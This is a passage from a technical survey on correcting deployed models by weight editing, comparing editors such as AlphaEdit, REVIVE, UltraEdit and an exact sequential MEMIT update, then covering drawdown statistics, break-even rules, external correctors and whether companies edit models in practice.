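Suppose a layer has three weights and one protected key, (1, 0, 0). P then sets the first entry of every change to zero. Three edits arrive in turn, and each has to raise the output for its own key by 1. Ignoring the size term, the smallest solutions are:

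| Edit | Key | Change in weights | Effect on the protected key | Effect on earlier edits | Effect on its own key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 on edit 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 on edit 1, 0.5 on edit 2 | 0.5 |

After two edits, no free direction is left. The third edit achieves only half of its change and shifts the output for edit 2 by the same amount. The output for the protected key still doesn't change, so when AlphaEdit has no free directions left, the edits begin to damage each other. The keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so a layer starts with fewer than 14,336 free directions.

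Ordinary text uses almost every direction a little, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if a change of length 1 along it causes a total squared disturbance of less than 0.01 over the protected keys. This total grows with the square of the change's length, so an accumulated change of length 100 could cause a total of up to 100.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in groups of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edits and 94.2 percent of rephrasings, while MEMIT succeeded on 65.7 and 64.7 percent. Each score is based on comparing two answers, so chance is about 50 percent. But AlphaEdit's score on neighboring facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent, because its condition protects only the sampled keys. On GPT-J, most of MEMIT's edits also succeeded, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was on neighboring facts, where it scored 75.5 percent and MEMIT scored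 63.6 percent.

### Where AlphaEdit breaks down

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and matched its success, rephrasing and neighbor scores to within about two points. They then continued to 10,000 edits. These are the success rates on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
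| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions run out at around 5,000 edits. That can't easily explain the GPT-J results, because the model would have had to lose everything by 5,000 edits and regain it by 10,000. They leave open whether an evaluation fault caused the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits, and their scores on rephrasings (86.8 percent for GPT-J and 56.9 percent for Llama-3-8B) are close to the reproduction's 89.7 and 60.8 percent. So the reproduction's results are probably sound at 10,000 edits but not at 5,000. If so, AlphaEdit keeps most of its performance on GPT-J but declines badly on Llama-3-8B.

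Llama-3-8B's general abilities also declined, with its F1 score on MMLU falling from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, AlphaEdit's scores on general language tasks collapsed completely after 8,000 edits.

AlphaEdit performs poorly on some models from the start. On Gemma-2-2B, it reached only 45.3 percent on CounterFact and 0.4 percent on ZsRE after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalization layer that rescales the feed-forward network's output. However, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports 81.2 percent for AlphaEdit on ZsRE with the larger Gemma-2-9B, so the design of the Gemma-2 family may not fully explain the poor results. The same paper reports zero for AlphaEdit on Mistral-7B.

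### REVIVE: protecting the strongest directions in the weights

AlphaEdit can protect only what its sample of text contains. REVIVE, from Zhang and colleagues, needs no sample because it uses the weight matrix itself to determine what to protect.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the component of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a factor called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. These input and output directions are the matrix's singular directions, and the dominant ones are those with the largest singular values.

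REVIVE can filter the changes from any editor that modifies weights. It removes the parts of a change that act on a weight matrix's dominant input directions or alter its dominant output directions. For example, in a matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the dominant part multiplies the first input number by 10 to give the first output number. If an editor proposes a change with rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5), REVIVE keeps only the 0.5. It removes 0.3 and 0.4 because they act on the dominant input direction, and 0.2 because it alters the dominant output direction. In a real layer, the owner sets a threshold τ, and REVIVE protects the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least that share of the total.

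Zhang and colleagues support this with three observations on Llama-3-8B. Keeping only the parts that make up the top 5 percent of the summed singular values preserved about 63 percent of the model's performance on general tasks. Random changes of equal size did severe damage in the dominant directions and almost none in the weakest. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The timing fits less well, because the model's abilities began to fall rapidly after about 1,000 edits, but the overall measure of drift in the dominant directions dropped sharply only after about 1,500.

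Better evidence comes from adding the filter to existing editors. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in groups of 100, the scores were:

| Editor | CounterFact, rephrasings | CounterFact, neighboring facts | ZsRE, edits | ZsRE, unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.4% | 89.7% | 35.7% | 31.8% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 32.0% |
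| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 90.6% | 30.5% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 93.4% | 31.7% |

Without REVIVE, MEMIT's scores on general tasks fell to near zero after 3,000 edits. With it, the edited models kept on average 86 percent of their original performance on these tasks after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also limited weight growth. In one layer of GPT-J, the weight norm rose from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, but only to 163 with REVIVE. Zhang and colleagues continued to 20,000 CounterFact edits, where success was on average 75 percent higher (in relative terms) with REVIVE than without it.

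Even with REVIVE, the edited model still scores almost 30 points lower on neighboring facts than the unedited model. The dominant directions seem to matter for general language ability, but protecting them does much less to preserve individual facts close to an edit.

### Lifelong normalization in UltraEdit and RLEdit

*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* introduces RLEdit, an editor that trains its hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits to avoid the mismatch that makes MEND fail over a sequence. The training loss at each step covers the current edit, several recent ones (with less weight on older edits) and unrelated inputs.

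UltraEdit has no hypernetwork and needs no practice edits. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, calculate each weight change directly:

1. Run the model on the edit example and record the activations *h* entering the chosen layer and the gradient *v* at its output. (MEND uses the same two vectors.)
2. Update a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of *h* and *v*, over all the edits so far.
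3. Subtract the mean from each entry and divide by the standard deviation, which gives *h̃* and *ṽ*.
4. Find the small weight change whose effect on each *h* is closest to −η‖*h̃*‖²*ṽ*, where η sets the strength of the edit.

Ma and colleagues call the normalization in steps 2 and 3 lifelong normalization and point out that RLEdit uses it too. When a group of n edits brings the total to N, the running mean changes by

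(n / N) × (mean of the new group − old running mean)

A small example shows why subtracting the mean could help. Suppose four edits have the gradients (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). The gradients (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the two edits push the layer's output in almost the same direction. Subtracting the mean, (4, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. The mean is not specific to any one correction, and it would have moved the model the same way at every edit.

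Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared size of an update stays below a fixed bound and updates for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular. Together, these properties limit how far the weights drift. If each update has length at most b, 200 updates in the same direction can move the weights by 200b, but 200 perpendicular updates can move them by only about 14b. Small updates also change the gradients slowly, which keeps the running statistics accurate for the next edit.

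The proof assumes that the true mean and spread of the gradients change less and less over time. Nobody can observe these directly, so Ma and colleagues checked that running estimates of them stabilize. This is weak support, because a running average stabilizes anyway as it includes more data. Their measurements of the updates are more convincing. Across 20,000 edits, successive UltraEdit updates to GPT-J stayed nearly perpendicular, and those to Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed bounded in size, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily.

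Removing the normalization doesn't always damage the model. Ma and colleagues removed it from StableEdit, their refinement of UltraEdit, and made 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. Edit success was 39.13 percent, compared with 39.14 percent for the unedited model, and the scores on rephrasings and unrelated questions were also within 0.05 points of the unedited model's. Ma and colleagues describe this result as a collapse, but the edits had almost no effect, probably because the raw gradients are far smaller than the normalized ones. Retuning η as well would better test whether normalization itself prevents damage.

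StableEdit starts with a few warm-up edits because early edits help later ones, presumably by making the running statistics more accurate. Even warm-up edits from an unrelated medical dataset worked, changing the final scores by only 0.43 points on average.

UltraEdit is also fast, taking 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.22 for RLEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues ran it for up to 2 million edits. On WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from Wikidata, Ma and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 79.6 percent after 17,000 edits to 69.0 percent after 500,000.

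### Choosing layers for each edit

RLEdit changes the same set of layers for every edit. *HiEdit* adds a second network that scores the layers using the edit example's gradients, then edits only the highest-scoring half. During training, this network's reward is the improvement over editing all the layers.

The paper tests the method on 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made one at a time. It measures edit retention as the average score on the 500 earliest edits and their rephrasings.

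| Layers edited | Edits | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Edit retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (RLEdit) | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| Random, in training and editing | 80.1% | 78.3% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| Chosen by HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

The choice of layers hardly affects edit success, as in earlier tests of single edits, but it does affect predictions the edit should leave unchanged. Editing fewer layers does not help by itself, since editing randomly chosen layers did worse than editing all of them. HiEdit's choice also varies less from edit to edit than the method's description suggests, because it selected layer 13 for more than 88 percent of the edits. The benefit was larger on Gemma-2-9B, where success rose from 69.1 to 82.1 percent.

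### Edits in groups and edits one at a time

Ma and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit and RLEdit, making 20,000 ZsRE edits in groups of 100. The two papers used versions of Llama-3-8B whose unedited scores are almost identical, so the results are roughly comparable. Each cell gives the scores on edits, rephrasings and unrelated questions.

| Editor | 20,000 edits, 100 at a time | 8,000 edits, one at a time |
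| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37%, 36%, 39% | 37%, 36%, 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 86%, 81%, 26% | 16%, 15%, 4% |
| RLEdit | 91%, 90%, 41% | 81%, 79%, 43% |
| UltraEdit | 90%, 87%, 50% | – |
| HiEdit | – | 82%, 80%, 48% |

AlphaEdit handled 20,000 edits applied in 200 weight updates, but not 8,000 edits applied one at a time. The number of updates therefore seems to matter more for this editor than the number of facts. Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE only with edits in groups of 100, so we don't know from their results how well it would work with edits applied one at a time. A model owner who can wait could collect corrections and apply them together.

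### Making a sequence equal to one batch edit

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* offers an explanation for AlphaEdit's problems. MEMIT can add 10,000 facts in one batch and leave the model usable, but it fails when the same facts are added one at a time. The paper derives a sequential update that gives exactly the same weights as the batch edit.

Let Δ be the total change so far and A the sum of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys and all edited keys, including the new one. For a new edit with key k, let r be the correction that the original model would need. Leaving out the constants that weight new facts against old ones, the update is

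new Δ = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹

Because A contains every earlier key, it limits changes along directions that earlier edits used. Subtracting Δk removes what earlier edits have already added to this key's output. MEMIT does neither when it treats each edit separately. AlphaEdit includes the earlier keys but doesn't subtract Δk.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the ordinary keys contribute 1 to A, and every edit has the key 1 and requires a correction of 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds 1/2 to the weight each time. One that includes earlier keys in A adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The exact update brings the total change to 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on.

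| Edits | Total change, ignoring earlier edits | Total change, including earlier keys | Total change, exact update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |

The paper proves the same pattern for whole matrices. The size of the weights grows at most in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier ones, and at most with the logarithm of that number if the editor includes their keys. With the exact update, their size stays below a fixed limit. These results assume that the keys and corrections stay bounded, which stops being true once a model starts to collapse. In the experiments, editors that ignored earlier edits failed within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with earlier keys included lasted until about 6,000 edits, when the model's weights suddenly grew and its abilities fell.

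The analysis also predicts that filtering each update afterward can only slow the growth, because the filter inherits the behavior of the underlying editor. Four such filters kept a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits working for only a few hundred more edits. REVIVE, which is also a filter, wasn't among the four.

The exact version of MEMIT made 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B:

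| Edits | Success | Rephrasings | Unrelated inputs | Sentiment | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 81.5% | 70.5% |

General abilities barely changed. The edits held equally well on ZsRE, with 90.9 percent success after 10,000 edits. The paper tested versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit with the same 10,000 edits on this model. Versions with the exact update did better over the long run than versions that ignored earlier edits or included only their keys. The comparison leaves out RLEdit and UltraEdit, so it doesn't show whether the exact update beats them.

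The update takes little memory, since the editor stores one matrix per layer instead of every past key. The order of the edits also doesn't affect the result. But the owner has to keep the original weights to measure each correction, and rounding errors can accumulate over thousands of steps. The sequential result equals the batch result only if the editor changes one layer or treats several layers independently. In standard MEMIT, a change in one layer alters the keys of the next, so the sequence can drift from the batch result. A batch edit can also damage the model, and a sequence that matches it exactly will do the same damage.

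### Do short factual tests show that ordinary use is unharmed?

The low score on unrelated inputs in the Qwen3-8B test is worrying because it was already 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits, when the sentiment and MMLU scores looked good. The paper's table gives no score for the unedited model. For comparison, an unedited Llama-3-8B scored 21.7 percent on CounterFact's neighboring facts when *HiEdit* required the right answer to be the model's top prediction.

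Measured success also drops under that stricter rule. After 8,000 single CounterFact edits, HiEdit scored 66.5 percent when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. When it had to be the top prediction, the score was 31.7 percent, and unrelated accuracy fell from 21.7 to 10.8 percent. RLEdit and AlphaEdit scored lower than HiEdit under the stricter rule, at 27.9 and 11.6 percent.

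Scores on unrelated questions can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with locality. UltraEdit raised them from 39 to 50 percent on ZsRE. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.3 percent on unrelated claims before any edits and 67.1 percent after 20,000. Presumably the unedited model was answering in the wrong format and the edits corrected this, and such a gain can hide a large loss of knowledge.

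Suresh and Hariharan examined text generated by models edited with AlphaEdit. After 2,000 edits, the models wrote incoherently even though their success scores were near perfect. Part of the cause was a fault in the published code, which also garbled the unedited models' text. Replacing the faulty function appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. The researchers couldn't determine whether another fault remains or AlphaEdit itself damages the models' writing, and tests that only compare the probabilities of two answers can't settle this.

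They also added tests of reading comprehension and of when a model refuses a request. On Llama-3-8B, the F1 score for yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The refusal test mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Scores on it held up until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, a change in safety behavior that tests of factual recall alone would have missed.

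An edited model can fail to give the corrected answer when the user asks in a different way. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, edited several facts about the same subject at once. After editing with a version of MEMIT designed for this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled 99.2 percent of the facts when the prompt was a statement like the one used for editing, but 75.5 percent when an instruction asked it to answer a question. With AlphaEdit, it recalled 63.8 percent on the instructed questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalled only 34.3 percent, compared with 22.4 percent before editing.

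Liu and colleagues trace part of this failure to C, the statistics of ordinary keys that MEMIT uses to protect other facts. In the earlier two-dimensional case, using C moved most of the weight change to the rarely used direction, giving (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.5, 0.5). If an instruction shifts the key by 0.2 in that direction, the output shifts by 0.18 instead of 0.1. RoSE, their editor, drops C and searches for a value that works across eight phrasings. After editing with RoSE, Qwen recalled 86.7 percent of the facts on the instructed questions, with almost no loss on unrelated facts.

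RoSE's advantage doesn't last over a sequence of edits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its combined score for edits, rephrasings and unrelated facts fell from 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 percent after 40. On Qwen, it was 64.9 percent after 40. Liu and colleagues designed RoSE for batches and say it isn't suited to lifelong editing, so these scores aren't evidence against UltraEdit or the exact update. But they weaken the argument by Liu and colleagues that editors don't need the protecting statistics. They argue that keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama. Overlaps this small hardly matter for one edit, but if 40 edits all push an unrelated output the same way, they add up to 1.6 times the effect of a full edit on Qwen and 4.4 times on Llama. This may be why Llama scored lower.

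## Deciding whether to deploy an edited model

Published averages can't tell a model's owner whether one particular edit is safe to deploy. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit to an image classifier as its success rate minus its side effects, so the best possible score is 1. Scores for edits to the same network had a standard deviation of 0.17, whereas the average hardly changed when they retrained the network from another random seed. The owner therefore has to test the edited model itself:

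1. Confirm that the prediction is wrong, and decide what the output should be.
2. Save the base model and its prediction for every held-out input.
3. Set limits for the damage, then make the edit.
4. Test the edited model on the case and on variants that the editor didn't use, such as crops, other camera angles or rephrased questions.
5. Compare the held-out predictions before and after the edit one by one, and list every prediction the edit broke.
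6. Inspect the classes nearest the fix, including near misses whose predictions should stay the same.
7. Retest all earlier corrections, with variants of each.
8. Accept the edit if it meets every limit. Otherwise, roll back to the saved model, and either retry with other settings or give up on the edit.

Confirming the label can be harder than it looks. Omnilert, for example, maintains that its detector was right to flag the Kenwood footage. The owner has to settle that question first, because every later test will count a match with a wrong label as a success.

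An owner who retries an edit needs a fresh held-out set for the final measurement, as when choosing a layer. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) repaired each model with one set of images, chose the best version with a second, and reported results on a third. It notes that some published methods used part of the test set for the repair.

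An accepted edit can be released gradually. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain deployed models. Many of them release a changed model to a growing share of users and keep several evaluation sets to cover important subgroups. A school could run an edited gun detector alongside the old one on a few cameras before switching over.

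### Checking that the model is at fault

A wrong prediction may be the first visible sign of a fault in the system around the model. Li and colleagues studied models that broke when moved to a new system. They planted faults of this kind in four vision models and gave each model to an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which could read and change the weights but could run the model only 50 times. After the first round, they stopped telling the agent whether anything was wrong. A repair counted if it recovered at least 80 percent of the lost score.

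Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 intact ones unchanged. Success depended almost entirely on the diagnosis. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where the diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Fine-tuning all the weights of an intact classifier on 500 labeled images lowered its accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points.

The agent often found the faulty layer by using statistics that some networks store from training. For each layer, one can compute

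deviation = median over channels of |log(variance measured now / variance stored from training)|

This value is near zero in a healthy layer and about 0.69 if a fault has doubled the variances. The fault is probably in the first layer where the value jumps. An owner can run this check on 50 unlabeled images. But the check needs trustworthy stored statistics, and all 12 faults the agent missed were in models without them.

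Li and colleagues later wrote a script, already knowing the kinds of fault to expect. It repaired 30 of 48 models, and the agent repaired 33 of the same 48. On five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired 15 of 15 models and the script repaired 4. Li and colleagues chose kinds that the script wasn't written to handle, so the result shows only that the agent doesn't need a list of possible faults. All the faults were synthetic and could be cleanly reversed, but real faults may not be cleanly reversible. If the owner still has the original model, comparing its weights and outputs with those of the deployed copy is simpler than using the agent or the script.

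### Testing whether the damage is real

Suppose an edit breaks *b* held-out predictions and repairs *c*. If it does no net harm, each changed prediction is as likely to be a repair as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. For the earlier example with 300 broken and 123 repaired predictions, the statistic is 177² / 423, or about 74, so the damage is real. For 12 broken and 8 repaired, it is 16 / 20 = 0.8, which could easily be chance, since twenty fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about half the time.

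The test gets its power from ignoring predictions that didn't change. If the owner treated the two accuracies in the first example, 93.70 and 91.93 percent, as coming from two separate sets of 10,000 images, the equivalent statistic would be only about 24.

A low statistic does not show that an edit is harmless. With n held-out inputs, the drawdown and its approximate 95 percent margin of error are

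drawdown = (b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c) / n

| Broken | Repaired | Held-out inputs | Drawdown (points) | Highest plausible drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 123 | 10,000 | 1.77 ± 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 8 | 500 | 0.8 ± 1.8 | 2.6 |

The last two rows have the same statistic, 0.8. But the 500 images can't rule out a drawdown larger than the one in the first row.

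The test also doesn't apply to inputs used to choose the edit. The five manual edits to an ImageNet classifier corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, which gives a high statistic of 8.0, but the researchers had chosen the edits using the same images.

The owner should then repeat the count for each class. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, define convenient measures for this:

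- Retention is the share of a class's correct predictions that stay correct, and harm is the rest.
- Gain is the share of a class's wrong predictions that become right.
- Spillover is the share of images from other classes that the corrected system assigns to this class.

In one experiment, a network was trained on six of seven facial emotions, and a second model was used to add the missing one. When the missing emotion was happiness, the combined system retained 98.9 percent of its correct predictions for fear but only 90.3 percent for anger and 87.6 percent for sadness.

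Finding no damage in a small class is weak evidence too. If an edit made the detector miss 3 percent of the pistols it used to catch, a random sample of 100 such pistols would show no misses about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 images.

### When an edit is worth its damage

Let *s* be the share of all queries that the edit fixes, counting the case itself and equivalent inputs. Let *r* be the cost of that error relative to the average error, and *d* the drawdown as a share of all queries. Over Q queries, the edit saves sQr and costs dQ, both measured in average errors. Q cancels, so the edit pays if

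s × r > d

Sinitsin and colleagues measured a 1.77-point drawdown with RMSProp on CIFAR-10. If the error is 100 times as harmful as the average one, a factor invented for illustration, then *s*, the case's share of queries, must exceed 0.0177 / 100, or about one query in 5,650. If the error is no worse than average, the share must exceed about one in 56. With the 0.146-point drawdown of their best-prepared ImageNet network and the same factor of 100, about one in 68,500 would be enough.

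The rule assumes that the errors an edit causes have average cost, which is often false. The next table varies only the cost of those errors, keeping the same drawdown and a cost of 100 for the error that the edit fixes.

| Errors caused per 10,000 queries | Total cost, in average errors | Share of queries the case must make up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 177 more errors, at average cost | 177 | 1 in 5,650 |
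| 177 more errors, each costing 10 | 1,770 | 1 in 565 |
| 300 broken predictions costing 10 each, 123 repaired ones saving 1 each | 2,877 | 1 in 348 |
| 300 broken predictions, of which 3 cost 1,000 each and the rest 1; 123 repaired ones saving 1 each | 3,174 | 1 in 315 |

In the last row, three very serious errors make the requirement about 18 times stricter, even though accuracy falls by the same amount as in the first row. For a gun detector, those errors could be three missed pistols. An owner who can't quantify the harm of such an error can instead reject any edit that causes one.

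The rule is safer if the share *s* counts only the inputs that the edit corrects, so if the edit works on half of the variants, the case has to be twice as common. It is also safer if *d* is the highest plausible drawdown instead of the measured one. Using 2.2 points instead of 1.77 raises the threshold to about one query in 4,600.

### Correctors outside the model

If an edit doesn't pay, the owner has other ways to correct the prediction:

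| Remedy | Does it reach similar inputs? | What can it break? | How can the owner undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight edit | Sometimes | Any prediction | Restore the saved weights |
| Separate corrector | If it detects them | Predictions on inputs where it steps in | Switch it off |
| Override | No | Nothing, if the stored answer is right | Delete the entry |
| Retraining | Usually, given enough examples | Any prediction | Restore the old model |

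An override with the right answer always passes the break-even rule because its drawdown is zero, but it rarely helps much because the exact same input seldom recurs.

A separate corrector is a second model that decides when to overrule the first. *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018) describes an early version. A classifier learns where the base model makes mistakes and sends the inputs it flags to a small patch network, which reads the base model's internal activations and gives its own answer. Lebedev and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to expect such detectors to work, which is that in a space with many dimensions, even a simple linear classifier can, with high probability, separate a model's errors from its correct predictions.

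In practice, detection is the weak point. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tested a corrector on medical images. It leaves the base model unchanged and works as follows:

1. A detector reads the base model's output probabilities and predicts whether the answer is wrong.
2. If so, a second classifier predicts whether the error is a dangerous one, such as confusing a benign lesion with a malignant one.
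3. If so, the system switches to the most probable class on the other side of that divide.

On 1,512 images of skin lesions, accuracy rose from 79.2 to 83.5 percent, and errors across the divide between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates present this as a 34 percent reduction in dangerous errors. Their breakdown looks less reassuring:

| Error | Base model | With the corrector |
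| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Wrong type of benign lesion | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong type of malignant lesion | 30 | 27 |

The whole reduction comes from fewer false alarms, while the number of missed malignancies rose by three. Looking only at these two kinds of error, the corrector avoids 78 false alarms and adds 3 missed cancers, so it pays only if a missed cancer costs less than 26 times as much as a false alarm. Many doctors would put the ratio higher. (The rise of three is small enough to be chance, but nothing in these counts suggests that the corrector catches more cancers.)

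On prostate tissue, missed cancers, the more serious error, fell from 136 to 115, and false alarms fell from 55 to 52. But the detector's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.09 with the actual errors, and about half of the predictions it flagged were right. Most of the useful information probably came from the second classifier, whose correlation was 0.84.

The corrector adds only 0.1 milliseconds per image, but it learns from many of the base model's past errors and can't target one chosen case. The gated memories described earlier are better for correcting a specific prediction.

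### A benchmark of corrections that arrive over time

*OCRR* (Grassi, 2026) tests how well a classifier learns from users' corrections while it is running. In the main test, the classifier sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. It starts with 67 of them, then receives a stream of questions of the other 10 types. After each wrong answer, it is given the right label and must update at once. At the end, Grassi measures accuracy on new questions of both the original and the added types, averaged over three runs.

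| System | What it does with a correction | Added types | Original types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example store | Stores the example; the nearest ones vote on later questions | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| Example store, at most 1,000 examples | The same, discarding some examples | 80.7% | 89.7% |
| kNN-LM | Stores the example; averages the vote with a frozen classifier | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Linear classifier | Takes one gradient step | 54.4% | 92.8% |
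| A-GEM | Takes one gradient step, without the part that raises the loss on stored examples | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| LoRA | Takes one gradient step on adapters throughout a language model | 77.1% | 10.8% |
| Frozen linear classifier | Nothing | 0% | 95.2% |

The systems that store examples did best on both measures. The unlimited example store is Grassi's own system, and the paper emphasizes its lead of more than 30 points over A-GEM at equal memory. The older kNN-LM was only 6 points behind it on the added types and was 1 point ahead on the original ones. The example store's advantage is clearer when users correct only one wrong answer in ten. It still reached 65.5 percent on the added types in that case, while nearly all the other systems scored zero.

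LoRA's collapse is a reason to avoid correcting a deployed model with repeated unprotected gradient steps. But its starting accuracy on the original types was only 67.5 percent, against about 95 percent for the others, so Grassi had not trained it well. Grassi also gave it no stored examples to train on again, and notes that adding them might help.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about fixing a single wrong prediction, because its corrections teach the system new classes instead of repairing mistakes within familiar ones, and they are all assumed to be right. If a correction has the wrong label, an example store reproduces the error, but the owner can find the entry and delete it. Storing an example takes about 10 microseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for a LoRA step.

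### Patch now, retrain later

Retraining can repair more errors than a small edit, as You and colleagues found when they compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. Each method tried to fix many errors at once, so these averages say little about a single fix:

| What the method changes | Errors repaired | Test predictions broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole network, by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.8% | 1.9% |
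| Selected neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.9% |

The first column is a share of the model's errors, and the second is a share of all test inputs. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier repaired more than 5 percent of the errors without lowering accuracy. In ten of those 11, the method changed the whole network.

Editing can break almost as many predictions as it repairs. On a dataset of mixed color and gray images, where the base model was 65.5 percent accurate, Editable Training repaired predictions for 12.6 percent of all test images (about 36 percent of the errors) and broke them for about 12.4 percent.

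Retraining from scratch also breaks some correct predictions, so a retrained model needs the same prediction-by-prediction comparison as an edited one. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) presents a training technique that limits this damage. When only the random seed changed, the technique reduced the average regression rate over three small image datasets from 1.53 to 0.69 percent. Sometimes the owner can't retrain at all. *PRUNE* (2025) mentions networks from a third party and networks whose training data is private.

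*Arachne* (2019), which introduced a method that searches for better values for a few weights, proposes patching a model temporarily until proper retraining is possible. The owner gets a quick fix first and, later, the broader correction that new data can bring. The same break-even rule applies to a temporary patch, because its benefits and damage both stop when the owner removes it. But using the patch only briefly limits the loss if the owner has underestimated the drawdown.

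In the meantime, the owner should add the case, its variants and some near misses to the training data, then test the retrained model on the case without the patch. If the model still gets it wrong, the owner can keep an override in place but has to make and test a new weight edit, because there is no reason to expect a change calculated for the old model to work on the new one.

You et al. also tried averaging the outputs of the original and repaired models. In their face-classifier example, this reduced the number of broken predictions and kept accuracy fairly high. However, averaging requires running both models, and the original model's output may outweigh the repaired model's, so the owner would have to retest the corrected case.

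### Do companies edit deployed models?

There seems to be no documented case of an organization editing a deployed model's weights to correct individual predictions. You and colleagues state that industry has not adopted the kinds of repair methods they tested. They cite *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 developers. The developers reportedly doubted that the methods work, because each paper tests them on different data, and they feared damage to fairness, robustness and predictions that users rely on.

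The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described other remedies. They retrain models on a regular schedule, add rules that block incorrect outputs, and take turns on call for failures. But they complained that these rules build up over time into a tangle of filters and checks.

The evidence on edit success and drawdown comes from research benchmarks, and there is no public record of how edited models have performed in deployment. Some companies may edit deployed models anyway. Forty interviews can't rule that out, and a company that did so would have little reason to publish it.
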